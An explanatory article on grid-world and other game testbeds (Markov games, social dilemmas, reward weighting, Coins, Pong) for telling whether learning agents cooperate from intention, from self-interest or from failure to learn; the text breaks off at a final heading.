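# Grid-World Testbeds for Telling Cooperative from Competitive Intentions in Learning Agents

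## Why behaviour alone does not show whether an agent means to cooperate

A grid world is a small simulated board on which agents move from square to square, gaining points at some squares and losing points for some actions. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science put two or more agents on a board to study how cooperation and competition arise. Because the researchers write the rules, they know exactly what each agent earns and can change it. This makes grid worlds convenient for testing whether an agent that helps another means to help, which is hard to settle elsewhere.

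Take a corridor one square wide, with a single alcove halfway along. Two agents enter from opposite ends, each heading for a goal at the far side, and neither can pass through the other. One steps into the alcove, which costs it a couple of moves, and the other walks by. Most observers would call the first agent cooperative. At least four explanations fit what it did:

- It gives weight to the other agent's success for its own sake. This is an other-regarding preference.
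- It expects the other agent to give way next time.
- A collision would cost it points, and the alcove was the cheapest way out.
- It has learned nothing better. Pushing ahead might have paid more, but training never led it to find that out.

Agents can make the same cooperative moves on the grid for different reasons. Some do so to get a favour in return or to avoid a collision, which is instrumental cooperation because it serves the agent's own reward. Others do so only because they have learned nothing better, and are hardly choosing to cooperate at all.

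### Markov games and learning by reward

Nearly all of the work on this question uses the Markov game (also called a stochastic game), a model of several agents acting over time. At each step the game is in some state, which in the corridor is the position of both agents. The agents all act at once, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions. Each agent then receives a reward from its own reward function. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses this framework for three kinds of game that differ only in their reward functions: games with a single shared reward, games whose rewards sum to zero, and the mixed-motive games in between.

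A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. To compare policies, we add up the rewards the agent receives under each one. Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay.

In symbols, a two-agent Markov game has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, action sets $\mathcal{A}_1$ and $\mathcal{A}_2$, a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s,a_1,a_2)$ that returns a probability distribution over next states, and a reward function $r_i(s,a_1,a_2)$ for each agent $i$. If the agents follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ from a starting state $s_0$, agent $i$ can expect the long-run payoff

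$$V_i^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\cdots\bigr].$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$. Both policies appear on the left, because what an agent earns depends on what its partner does.

The discount factor determines whether a return favour is worth waiting for. Suppose an agent loses one point by stepping aside now and gains two when the favour is returned twenty steps later. The favour's present value is about 1.64 points with $\gamma=0.99$, which makes stepping aside worthwhile, but only about 0.24 with $\gamma=0.9$, which is less than the point lost.

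Agents usually find their policies by trial and error. In Q-learning, a standard method, agent $i$ keeps an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the long-run payoff from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step nudges it towards a target $y$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action $b$ now open to it:

$$y=r_i+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(s',b),\qquad Q_i^{\text{new}}(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl(y-Q_i(s,a)\bigr),$$

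where $s'$ is the state that followed and $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. The partner's reward appears nowhere in this rule. Unless the experimenter has written it into $r_i$, the partner's success affects learning only through what it does to the agent's own score. Also, in the simplest version, which stores its estimates in a table, each update touches only the action the agent actually took. An action it has stopped trying keeps whatever estimate it had, however wrong. That is how an agent comes to have "learned nothing better".

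### When cooperation is a dilemma

An agent that steps aside gives only weak evidence that it means to cooperate if stepping aside is also its most rewarding option. Researchers therefore favour social dilemmas, in which mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection but each agent has a reason to defect. These dilemmas are usually defined by four payoffs. Each agent gets the reward $R$ when both cooperate and the punishment $P$ when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff $T$ and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff $S$.

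Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call a game a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy the inequalities below. The last column shows whether each inequality holds in their Prisoner's Dilemma example, where $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$.

| Inequality | What it requires | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $R>P$ | Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection | $3>1$ |
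| $R>S$ | Mutual cooperation beats being exploited | $3>0$ |
| $2R>T+S$ | Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other | $6>4$ |
| $T>R$ or $P>S$ | There is some reason to defect | $4>3$ and $1>0$ |

Defection is as poor a guide to an agent's motive as cooperation, because an agent can defect out of greed or fear. Greed is a reason to defect when exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating with one ($T>R$), and fear is a reason when defecting against a defector earns more than cooperating with one ($P>S$). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both incentives, so defecting earns more in a single round whatever the partner does. Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. An agent that defects in a Stag Hunt would earn the most if both cooperated, but it may not trust its partner to do so.

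An agent in a grid world can only step, turn or wait, and no single action means "cooperate". Leibo and colleagues therefore apply labels such as "cooperative" to whole policies and define $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$ as long-run payoffs. For example, $R$ is $V_i$ when both agents follow a cooperative policy.

### Incentives, behaviour and intention

The inequalities describe a game's incentives. Behaviour is what a policy does in that game, and intention is why the policy does it. Writers often confuse the three, calling agents competitive because their rewards conflict, or a policy well-meaning because it shares.

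Agents with the same incentives can learn to cooperate or defect, depending on how they are trained. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs throughout, each agent maximising only its own return. Agents ended up cooperating when they played half of their training episodes against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. They ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner, or when they knew from the start whom they faced.

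The agents learned to cooperate by trying to extort each other. An agent that trains with many kinds of partner learns to adapt to whichever one it meets. Another agent can then extort it by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, even though training rewarded neither agent for the other's success.

Behaviour alone does not establish intention. The most careful evidence comes from simulated markets, where cooperation between two learning sellers means keeping prices high at the buyers' expense. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) distinguish between sellers that keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation and sellers that are merely missing a chance to earn more. They gave two Q-learning sellers no memory of past prices, so neither could punish the other and the only equilibrium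 was to charge barely more than cost. Sellers that started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn, and did not explore at random, still settled on prices well above cost, but with random exploration they learned to compete.

When Calvano and colleagues gave patient sellers a one-period memory, random exploration led to high prices too. This time, when one seller was forced to cut its price, the other also cut, and prices then recovered. They interpreted this as genuine collusion backed by punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested that interpretation on 1,024 trained pairs in a closely related market, with learning switched off. They found the same response to a price cut in almost every pair, but in 960 pairs the rival also dropped its price below the starting level after a forced price *rise*. The stronger evidence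 against the collusion interpretation is that the best possible deviation against each frozen partner raised profit by 17.5% on average.

The price rise alone would not settle the matter, since a seller might sensibly punish any departure from an agreed price. But deviating was profitable despite the punishment, so these sellers cooperated because they had never tried deviating, not because the threat of punishment deterred them.

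Cooperation also differs from coordination, which means fitting one's actions to another's. Two people who meet in a wide corridor and both dodge to the same side have failed to coordinate, though neither meant any harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* uses "miscoordination" for such failures among agents with the same goal, and "conflict" for failures to cooperate among agents with different goals. Competitors coordinate too. Leibo and colleagues point out that blocking a rival in a narrow corridor takes as much attention to its movements as letting it through. In Gathering, one of their grid games, agents with smaller neural networks attacked less, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of learning to aim. An agent may therefore seem peaceful only because it aims poorly.

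### Three working meanings of "intention"

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) notes that intention has no universally accepted definition and that applying the word to artificial agents is contentious. Studies of trained policies use one of three working meanings.

An agent's intention can be defined by the reward it was trained on, so that an agent trained only on its own score is selfish and one trained on the joint score is cooperative. The experimenter knows this reward exactly, but it describes what training encouraged, and the policy may have learned something else, as the sellers did. This definition also puts every agent that Weis and colleagues trained in the same category, even though some cooperated and others defected.

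In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) ask which of two ways of planning better explains an agent's moves. A cooperative planner chooses moves that are good for the pair, while a competitive planner chooses moves that are good for itself, assuming that the other player does the same. The observer compares the two using Bayes' rule, $P(I\mid D)\propto P(D\mid I)\,P(I)$, where $I$ is the planning mode and $D$ the observed moves. This needs no access to the agent's training, so it works on people too, but it can only select a plan that the observer has already listed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that both players may reach their goals by luck in a coordination game, whereas in a social dilemma that outcome is consistent only with a cooperative intention. That holds if those two plans are the only candidates. The moves of an agent repeating a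 habit it never learned to improve on would fit the cooperative plan just as well.

An experimenter can investigate why an agent steps aside in the corridor by changing its incentives. Ward and colleagues informally propose that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it too. The experimenter could start by waiving the collision penalty. If the agent now pushes ahead, it had been stepping aside to avoid the penalty. If it still steps aside, the experimenter can also make this the last meeting, so the partner cannot return the favour. If it steps aside even then, the experimenter can guarantee the partner its points whatever happens. An agent that cared about the partner's score now has no reason to step aside, but an agent acting from habit still will.

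This reading is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a reason, but it also requires the most of the agent. A policy frozen after training may be unable to detect that the penalty is gone. Retraining it under the new rules avoids this problem, but the experimenter is then studying a new policy. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it keeps choosing well when its surroundings change, which many trained agents fail to do.

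The three readings can classify the same agent differently. An agent might be trained only on its own score, step aside just as a cooperative planner would, and push ahead once the collision penalty is removed. It is selfish on the first reading, because of what it was trained on, cooperative on the second, because it moves as the planner would, and a collision-avoider on the third, because it stops giving way without the penalty.

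### Why one choice labelled "cooperate" is a weak test

The simplest experiment offers an agent two options, one of which the experimenter has labelled "cooperate", and records a single choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, cooperating loses the agent points and the other player cannot return the favour, which seems to rule out two of the selfish explanations.

A trained agent's policy forms over thousands of rounds, so a single cooperative choice may be a habit from a setting in which favours were returned. It may also result from a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues describe work by Banchio and Mantegazza on Q-learners that play the Prisoner's Dilemma without memory. Such agents cannot reciprocate and ought to learn to defect, but with too little random exploration they can end up alternating between cooperation and defection, so a single observation could make one look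 cooperative.

An agent's observed action may not be the one it intended. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, study a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each intended action has a fixed chance of flipping before it takes effect. After seeing one defection, an observer should still think the partner meant to cooperate only if the observer's earlier confidence was higher than one minus the error rate. With a 10% error rate, an observer who was 80% sure that the partner meant to cooperate should drop to about 31%. Watching a steady partner for more rounds helps the observer infer which action the partner was trying to take, but not why.

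A choice between two labelled options also discards most of the evidence an observer could use. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues remark that cooperation in real interactions unfolds over a series of moves rather than at a single moment. If an agent waits in the alcove when its partner is coming through, but walks straight on when the partner turns off elsewhere, its moves show at least that the detour depends on the partner, which a single recorded "cooperate" cannot show.

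## The rules of a two-player grid game: goals, move costs and collisions

An agent's detour is informative only if an observer can tell what it cost the agent and what it spared the partner. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used a grid game in which the players' scores supply much of this information. They took its rules from Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, who had designed five small boards to try out a method for finding fair equilibria. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing alone.) The rules are:

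- On each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to step up, down, left or right, or to stay where they are.
- Every attempted move costs 1 point, even if it fails. Staying put is free.
- A player that reaches a goal of its own colour earns 10 points, and the round ends at once for both players. Both can therefore score only by arriving on the same turn.
- If both try to enter the same square, chance decides which of them gets in. The other stays where it was, and both pay for the attempt.
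- A player cannot enter a square while the other stays on it, and the two cannot swap places.

In the original version, a player earned 100 points for reaching a goal and usually lost 1 point per move, so a detour of two extra moves used up 2% of the prize. With a prize of 10 points, the same detour would use up 20%. Each round of the original also had a 5% chance of ending after every turn, so delay reduced a player's chance of reaching the goal.

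### What the rules let an observer see

Because of the move cost, a player that steps aside for the other loses a point. The cost also distinguishes a player that waited from one that tried to move and failed. Both end the turn on the square where they began, but only the one that tried to move loses a point. A player that loses the draw for a contested square has not given way, though it would appear to have done so in a record of positions alone.

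A player that accepts a lower score is not necessarily making a sacrifice, because the alternative may have been worse. Munoz de Cote and Littman adapted one of their boards from Hu and Wellman's *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003). It gives both players a short central path and a side path through a wall that lets a player pass only half the time. Each player prefers the centre, but the side is the better choice if the other is taking the centre. In one equilibrium, the player in the centre averages 88.3 points and the player at the side averages 43.7. The player at the side is making its best reply to the other's choice, even though it looks accommodating.

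The round ends as soon as one player reaches its goal, so each player can affect the other's score. A player next to its goal can wait for its partner or step in and end the round before its partner can score. If the players are different distances from their goals, they will arrive together only if one of them adjusts its timing.

The rules on occupied squares make blocking possible, since a player can keep a narrow passage closed just by standing in it. On the board that Munoz de Cote and Littman call "compromise", neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. They tried several ways of planning on it, with results that ought to worry anyone who reads motives from collisions:

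- Players that planned for the worst possible opponent stood still for ever, to save the move costs, and scored 0.
- Players that each assumed the other would help rammed each other until the round stopped, for an average of −20.
- Players that each chose what was best for themselves, given the other's behaviour, took turns getting out of the way. One stepped onto the other's goal to let it past, and the other then kept its distance until the first had moved back. They arrived together and averaged 68.2 and 70.1.

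The ramming came from too much faith in the other player, and the politeness came from self-interest.

### A dilemma on nine squares

A strip of nine squares is enough to create a social dilemma. A and B are the players, *a* and *b* are their private goals, and the star is a goal that rewards whichever player enters it.

```
a  .  .  A  *  B  .  .  b
```

Each player is three steps from its private goal and one step from the shared one. We assume for now that a player goes either out to its private goal or in to the centre.

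| A's plan | B's plan | What happens | A's points | B's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out | Out | Both arrive on turn 3, after three moves each | 7 | 7 |
| Out | In | B scores on turn 1, when A has moved once | −1 | 9 |
| In | Out | A scores on turn 1, when B has moved once | 9 | −1 |
| In | In | They collide; the winner gets 9 and the loser −1 | 4 on average | 4 on average |

In the notation for social dilemmas, $R=7$, $T=9$, $S=-1$ and $P=4$, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Going in earns 9 rather than 7 if the partner goes out, and 4 on average rather than −1 if the partner goes in.

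Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduce their game with nearly the same matrix. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both compete. If only one competes, that player gets 8 and the other gets −1. These payoffs also satisfy every inequality for a Prisoner's Dilemma, since $7>4$, $7>-1$, $14>8-1$, $8>7$ and $4>-1$.

The matrix does not give the exact payoffs of a board, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their board only "conceptually related" to it. A player that scores 8 has made two moves, by which time a partner walking to its own goal has lost 2 points, not 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma board of Munoz de Cote and Littman has its shared goal two steps away and its private goals three steps away. With a prize of 10, its payoffs would differ from the matrix's but create the same dilemma. Each player would score 7 if both go to their private goals, and 3 on average if both go to the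 shared goal. If only one goes to the shared goal, that player would score 8 and the other −2.

Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, proposes a measure of how much a player gives up by cooperating. This measure, called the temptation, is what the player would earn by making its best reply to a cooperating partner, minus what it earns by cooperating too. If cooperating means going out, the temptation is 2 points on the strip and 1 point on the board with the more distant centre, so going out is somewhat better evidence of restraint on the strip.

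### Waiting beside the goal

Munoz de Cote and Littman expected their method to send both players to the private goals. Instead, it produced a strategy in which one player walks up to the shared goal, waits beside it, and steps in just as the other reaches its private goal. On the strip, A already stands beside the centre. If A waits for two turns and enters on the third, while B walks to its private goal, A earns 9 and B earns 7, for a total of 16 points rather than 14.

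B gave up more than A, so an observer would be wrong to credit both players with the same sacrifice. While A stood still on the first turn, B could have taken the centre for 9 points, and it gave up 2 of them by walking out. B also relied on A not to rush in, which would have left B with −1. Once B had set off, A lost nothing by waiting, because it would have earned the same 9 points by rushing in. A did take a risk on the first turn, because if B had gone in, A would have ended with 0 instead of the average of 4 from contesting the square.

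A small penalty for delay would make A's patience measurable. If the round had a 5% chance of stopping after each turn, as in the original rules, waiting two turns would cut A's expected score from 9 to about 8.1. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) uses grid games with similar rules in which a player loses 0.1 points for staying put. On the strip, that penalty would leave A with 8.8 after a two-turn wait.

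The option of waiting also makes some first moves ambiguous. When the shared goal is two steps away, a player that intends to wait beside it and a player that intends to grab it both start by stepping inwards, so an observer can't tell them apart until the next turn. In Kleiman-Weiner's study, people who watched such a game judged an inward step slightly competitive, but if the player then waited, they rated the two players equally cooperative.

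### When joint success is evidence of cooperation

Now put the players on separate rows.

```
A  .  .  a
B  .  .  b
```

Both players walk straight to their goals and earn 7, as they do when both go out on the strip. This time neither has a more profitable plan, and a player that had never noticed its partner would do the same, so joint success here is not evidence of either player's intentions.

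Some boards without a conflict of interest still require coordination. On one that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used, the players can go round clockwise or anticlockwise, and either direction is equally good for both as long as they choose the same one, so selfish players have as much reason to coordinate as kind ones.

Suppose that on the strip a cooperative player goes out in 19 rounds out of 20, and a competitive player does so in one, by mistake. An undecided observer who sees a player go out should then be 95% confident that the player is cooperative. On the separate rows, the same move earns the same score, but both kinds of player walk straight ahead, so the observer should stay at 50%.

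Even on the strip, the observer has learned only that the player is following a cooperative plan. If the same pair will meet again, the plan may be selfish. Suppose B will go out for as long as A does, but will go in for ever after A goes in once. By going in, A gains 2 points now and loses 3 in every later round, because it averages 4 instead of 7. If $\delta$ is the chance that another round follows, a selfish A should keep going out when

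$$\frac{7}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;9+\frac{4\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when }\delta\ge 0.4.$$

Munoz de Cote and Littman's method uses this principle, backing up mutually beneficial play with threats. In the experiments of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, people played thirty rounds with the same partner without knowing the number in advance. For most of that time, a player who cared only about their own points had good reason to go out.

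### Who goes round: efficiency and fairness

On another board, one player has to go around the other and earns 7, while the player that waits earns 9. A two-by-two board is enough to produce these payoffs. Here "A/b" means that A starts on B's goal, and "B/a" means that B starts on A's goal.

```
 .     .
A/b   B/a
```

The players cannot swap places, but A can go around B by moving up, right and down, reaching its goal on the third turn. B moves only once, stepping left into the other goal on that same turn. If B goes around instead, the scores are reversed.

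The pair earns 16 points either way, so both plans are equally efficient. They differ only in who gets the larger share. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues represent this with a planner that gives weight $w$ to one player's points and $1-w$ to the other's. If $w$ is the weight on A, the plan in which A goes round is worth

$$7w+9(1-w)=9-2w,$$

and the plan in which B goes round is worth $9w+7(1-w)=7+2w$. The two are equal at $w=\tfrac12$. Above that, the planner sends B round.

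A may take the detour out of self-interest rather than generosity. If A expects that B will never give way, going round earns A 7 and standing still earns 0. One round is also too few to show whether the pair is sharing fairly, so an observer has to keep watching to see who takes the next detour. Over many rounds, players that alternate average 8 each, whereas if A always goes round, A averages 7 and B averages 9.

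If one player keeps taking the long way, the other may be exploiting it, or the pattern may have begun as an arbitrary way of avoiding a collision. In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a player that has taken the long way once becomes more likely to take it again, because both players revise their idea of whose points count for more.

Munoz de Cote and Littman aim for equal shares by maximizing the smaller of the two players' gains over what each could secure by playing defensively. On a board where one player starts with an advantage, the players can arrive together, which earns the advantaged player 42.1 points and the other 32.1. In roughly one round in ten, the advantaged player instead lets the other reach a nearer goal, scoring −10 while the other scores 85. Both then average about 37.2. Someone who saw only one of those rounds would mistake the advantaged player for an altruist,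 when it is giving back part of its lead.

Players who want to cooperate can also lose points because they have not agreed on who does what. Kleiman-Weiner calls this loss the cost of autonomy: what a player could expect if a single planner controlled both, minus what it can expect when each carries out the cooperative plan separately. On the nine-square strip, a single planner would always have one player wait and the other go out, for an average of 8 each. Suppose instead that each player picks one of those roles at random, and picks again if both wait. They take different roles half the time and average 8. A quarter of the time both go out and earn 7, and otherwise they are back where they started. The expected score $V$ therefore satisfies

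$$V=\tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac14\cdot 7+\tfrac14 V,$$

which gives about 7.67. The missing third of a point has nothing to do with either player's willingness to cooperate.

### Changing one rule at a time

Small rule changes can remove the dilemma without changing the board. The table gives payoffs on the nine-square strip, again for players that either go out or go in.

| Rules | Both out ($R$) | In against out ($T$) | Out against in ($S$) | Both in, on average ($P$) |
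| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 7 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Moves are free | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Goals stay open until both players score | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7.5 |

Without a move cost, going in against a partner that goes out earns no more than going out would. This removes greed as a motive, so the only reason left to go in is fear that the partner will go in too. A player that goes out still shows some trust but no longer gives anything up. Detours also lose their meaning, because a longer path to the goal carries no penalty.

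Other rules can also provide evidence about motives. In Coins, the grid game used in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), each coin matches the colour of one of the two players. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. A player that could easily take such a coin but leaves it gives up 1 point and spares the other player a 2-point loss, regardless of the path it took.

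If the round continues until both players have scored, a player that heads for its private goal still gets its 7 points when the other reaches the centre first. If both head for the centre, the loser of the collision can turn round and walk to its private goal. It finishes with 6 points after deductions for four attempted moves, while the winner gets 9. Both players heading for the centre now yields an average of 7.5 points each, more than the 7 they get by both heading for their private goals, so the dilemma disappears. Rushing for the centre is then no longer a sign of competition, nor is joint success a sign of restraint.

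*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made this change when it reused the game with language models, and also gave both players the same reward. Under those rules neither player can gain from failing to finish, so a pair that doesn't finish has failed to coordinate.

In the corridor with a single alcove, either player can refuse to let the other through. *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) used a hallway five squares long and three wide. The players start at opposite ends of the middle row, each on the other's goal. They can pass each other on any two different rows, so at least one has to leave the middle row, but either can do it. A player standing still cannot block this hallway, so letting the other through is weak evidence of goodwill. Even players choosing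 rows at random would pick different ones two times out of three.

Ho and colleagues paid a bonus only when both players arrived together, so the players had nothing to compete for. The 23 pairs that succeeded in more than half of their 20 rounds averaged 17.5 joint arrivals and changed how they passed each other in only 14% of rounds. Their steady choice of rows is evidence that they had settled on a convention, but not that they cared about their partners, since each player needed the other to arrive to earn the bonus.

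Adding the move cost and the 10-point prize to this hallway would restore part of the lost evidence. A player that leaves the middle row needs six moves to reach its goal, so it would earn 4 points. A player that stays in the row needs four moves and can wait for two turns without penalty, so it would earn 6. The scores would at least show which player had taken the detour.

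## Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

The nine-square strip is a dilemma for players that care only about their own points. An experimenter can keep the board and its scoring and instead change what training rewards, by adding some multiple of the partner's points to the agent's own. If $r_i$ is what agent $i$ scores and $r_j$ is what its partner scores, the training reward becomes

$$U_i=r_i+\lambda\,r_j.$$

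The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a partner's point counts relative to one of the agent's own. With $\lambda=-1$, every point the partner gains lowers the agent's reward by one, so two such agents have exactly opposed interests. With $\lambda=0$ the agent is selfish, and with $\lambda=1$ both agents train on the same total. The table applies four weights to the payoffs on the strip.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Both out | In against out | Out against in | Both in, on average |
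| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (opposed) | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0 (selfish) | 7 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.5 (mixed) | 10.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 1 (shared) | 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With a weight of 0.5 on the partner's points, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt. Going out is better if the partner goes out (10.5 against 8.5), but going in is better if the partner goes in (6 against 3.5). Greed disappears once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25, while fear lasts until $\lambda$ reaches 1. Two agents that put real weight on each other's points and have learned their rewards correctly can therefore still look competitive, because both may rush for the centre and neither would gain by changing its plan alone.

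### Social value orientation as an angle

Social psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. They often draw it as an angle $\theta$ on a graph with one's own points along the horizontal axis and the other's points up the vertical axis:

$$U_i=r_i\cos\theta+r_j\sin\theta.$$

This is the same weighted sum up to scale, with $\lambda=\tan\theta$. At −45° a player is fully opposed to its partner, at 0° it is selfish, and at 45° it counts both players' points equally. At 90° only the partner's points matter, which corresponds to no finite $\lambda$. On the strip, greed disappears at about 14°.

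McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use the angle differently. Their agents have a target angle $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$, and lose reward when the actual division of points departs from it:

$$U_i=r_i-w\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}}-\theta(R)\bigr|,\qquad \theta(R)=\arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents and $w$ sets the size of the penalty. This isn't a weighted sum, and the difference affects what it means to call a 45° agent "prosocial". In the earlier plan, A waits beside the centre and earns 9 while B walks out and earns 7. If both walk out, they earn 7 each. With a weighted sum at 45°, B prefers that A wait, because the pair earns 16 rather than 14. With a target of 45°, B prefers that both walk out, because it earns 7 either way and the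 uneven split adds a penalty.

An agent with a target of 90° can move closer to it by earning less, even if nobody else earns more. Its own points still count in its favour through $r_i$, so it is not a pure altruist.

### A known motive to check measures against

Experimenters can set $\lambda$ or $\theta$ for a learning agent, whereas they cannot set how much one person cares about another. They can therefore check any proposed measure of intention by training agents with several different weights, computing the measure from the agents' moves alone, and seeing whether it recovers the weights.

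McKee and colleagues' agents pass a simple version of this check. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some of the five players leave the orchard to clean a river. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples dies for good once somebody eats its last apple. In the one mixed population examined for each game, agents with higher target angles cleaned more of the river in Cleanup and left more of the last apples uneaten in HarvestPatch. But in both games, the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their angles implied.

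The relationship was much weaker in populations whose members all had the same angle. In Cleanup, populations set to 45° earned a collective return of 1.1, hardly better than the −9.9 of selfish populations, while populations set to 90° earned 564. An observer would have had trouble telling the 45° agents from selfish ones by score alone.

Even in the 90° populations, not all agents behaved altruistically. Most worked for the group, while a few specialised in collecting the apples, since someone had to eat them for the others to be rewarded. An observer would call those few selfish and would be right about their behaviour, but their training reward had the same form and target as everyone else's.

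When a measure of intention doesn't match the weight, the measure may be wrong, or the agent may never have learned the motive the weight was meant to produce. It helps to check first whether the policy scores well on its own training reward. If another policy would earn far more, the agent's moves may reflect its training more than its motives.

### Turning one reward from competition to cooperation

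An early study that varied the weight used the video game Pong, which is not a grid world. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two Q-learning agents, one for each paddle, that saw only the screen. A player who missed the ball always lost 1 point. They varied the reward $\rho$ for getting the ball past the other player from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, where both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out.

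This reward scheme is equivalent to the weighted sum. Suppose a player's own score is −1 for each ball it misses and 0 otherwise. When its partner misses, the player's training reward is $0+\lambda\times(-1)$, so $\rho=-\lambda$. The sweep therefore runs from opposed rewards through selfish ones to shared ones. Some results after training are below.

| Scoring reward $\rho$ | Weight $\lambda$ | Paddle hits per point | Frames before serving |
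| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | 409.5 | 592 |
| −1 | 1 | 654.7 | 393 |

As the reward for scoring falls, rallies, measured in hits, first get shorter, then lengthen slightly, and then become about 66 times as long between $\rho=-0.5$ and $\rho=-0.75$. This is hard to reconcile with Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, a later popular account by members of the team, which describes the change in behaviour as smooth. Rally length also varies enormously between games at the last two settings, because the agents only sometimes found a way to keep the ball going indefinitely, by facing each other and hitting it straight across.

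Rally length is a poor guide to the weight. Agents with $\lambda=0.5$ had rallies about as long as those of fully opposed agents, for which a long rally means only that both are good at returning the ball. Serving time reflects whether scoring is rewarded. Once scoring no longer earned anything, the agents stopped choosing to serve, and play mostly restarted through the random actions that the researchers had built in. This was true of both selfish and cooperative agents, since refusing to play is the best policy for either when a rally can only bring a loss or nothing.

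### Coins

In Coins, an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour earns 1 point, but the partner loses 2. The agent's choices are therefore a more direct sign of how it weighs its partner's points. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, credit the game to Lerer and Peysakhovich, who proposed it as a richer alternative to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

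If both players take every coin they can reach, about half of what they pick up will be in the partner's colour. A matching coin adds 1 point to the pair's total, and a mismatching one adds $1-2=-1$. The average is

$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-1)=0,$$

and since the players are in the same position, each averages zero too. If both took only their own colour, every coin would add a point.

The weighted reward shows what different motives would make of a coin of each colour:

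| Weight $\lambda$ | Coin of own colour | Coin of partner's colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (opposed) | 1 | 3 |
| 0 (selfish) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (mixed) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (shared) | 1 | −1 |

Coins is unusually good at separating indifference from hostility because a selfish agent has no reason to pass over a nearby coin of either colour, while an opposed agent gains most by taking its partner's coins. An agent does better by leaving its partner's coins once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. If the partner will collect any coin it leaves, the threshold falls to $1/3$, because leaving the coin is then worth $\lambda$ and taking it is worth $1-2\lambda$.

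Taking mostly coins of one's own colour is weaker evidence of cooperation than leaving the other colour alone. When several coins are within reach and the partner grabs everything, a selfish agent should also go for its own coins first, because it loses 2 points for each one the partner takes.

Agents trained only on their own points can also learn to leave their partner's coins. Foerster and colleagues compared ordinary learners, which treat the partner as a fixed part of the world, with learners that account for how their own behaviour will change what the partner learns next. The ordinary learners collected coins regardless of colour. Pairs of the other learners took their own colour about 80% of the time, or 0.6 points per coin for the pair. The share fell to about 60% when these agents had to estimate the partner's policy from its moves instead of having direct access to it.

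The weight on the partner's points was zero throughout. Judging generosity by coin colour would make the 80% agents seem fairly prosocial, but they had learned to cooperate because cooperation affected their own returns.

### Do people see the difference?

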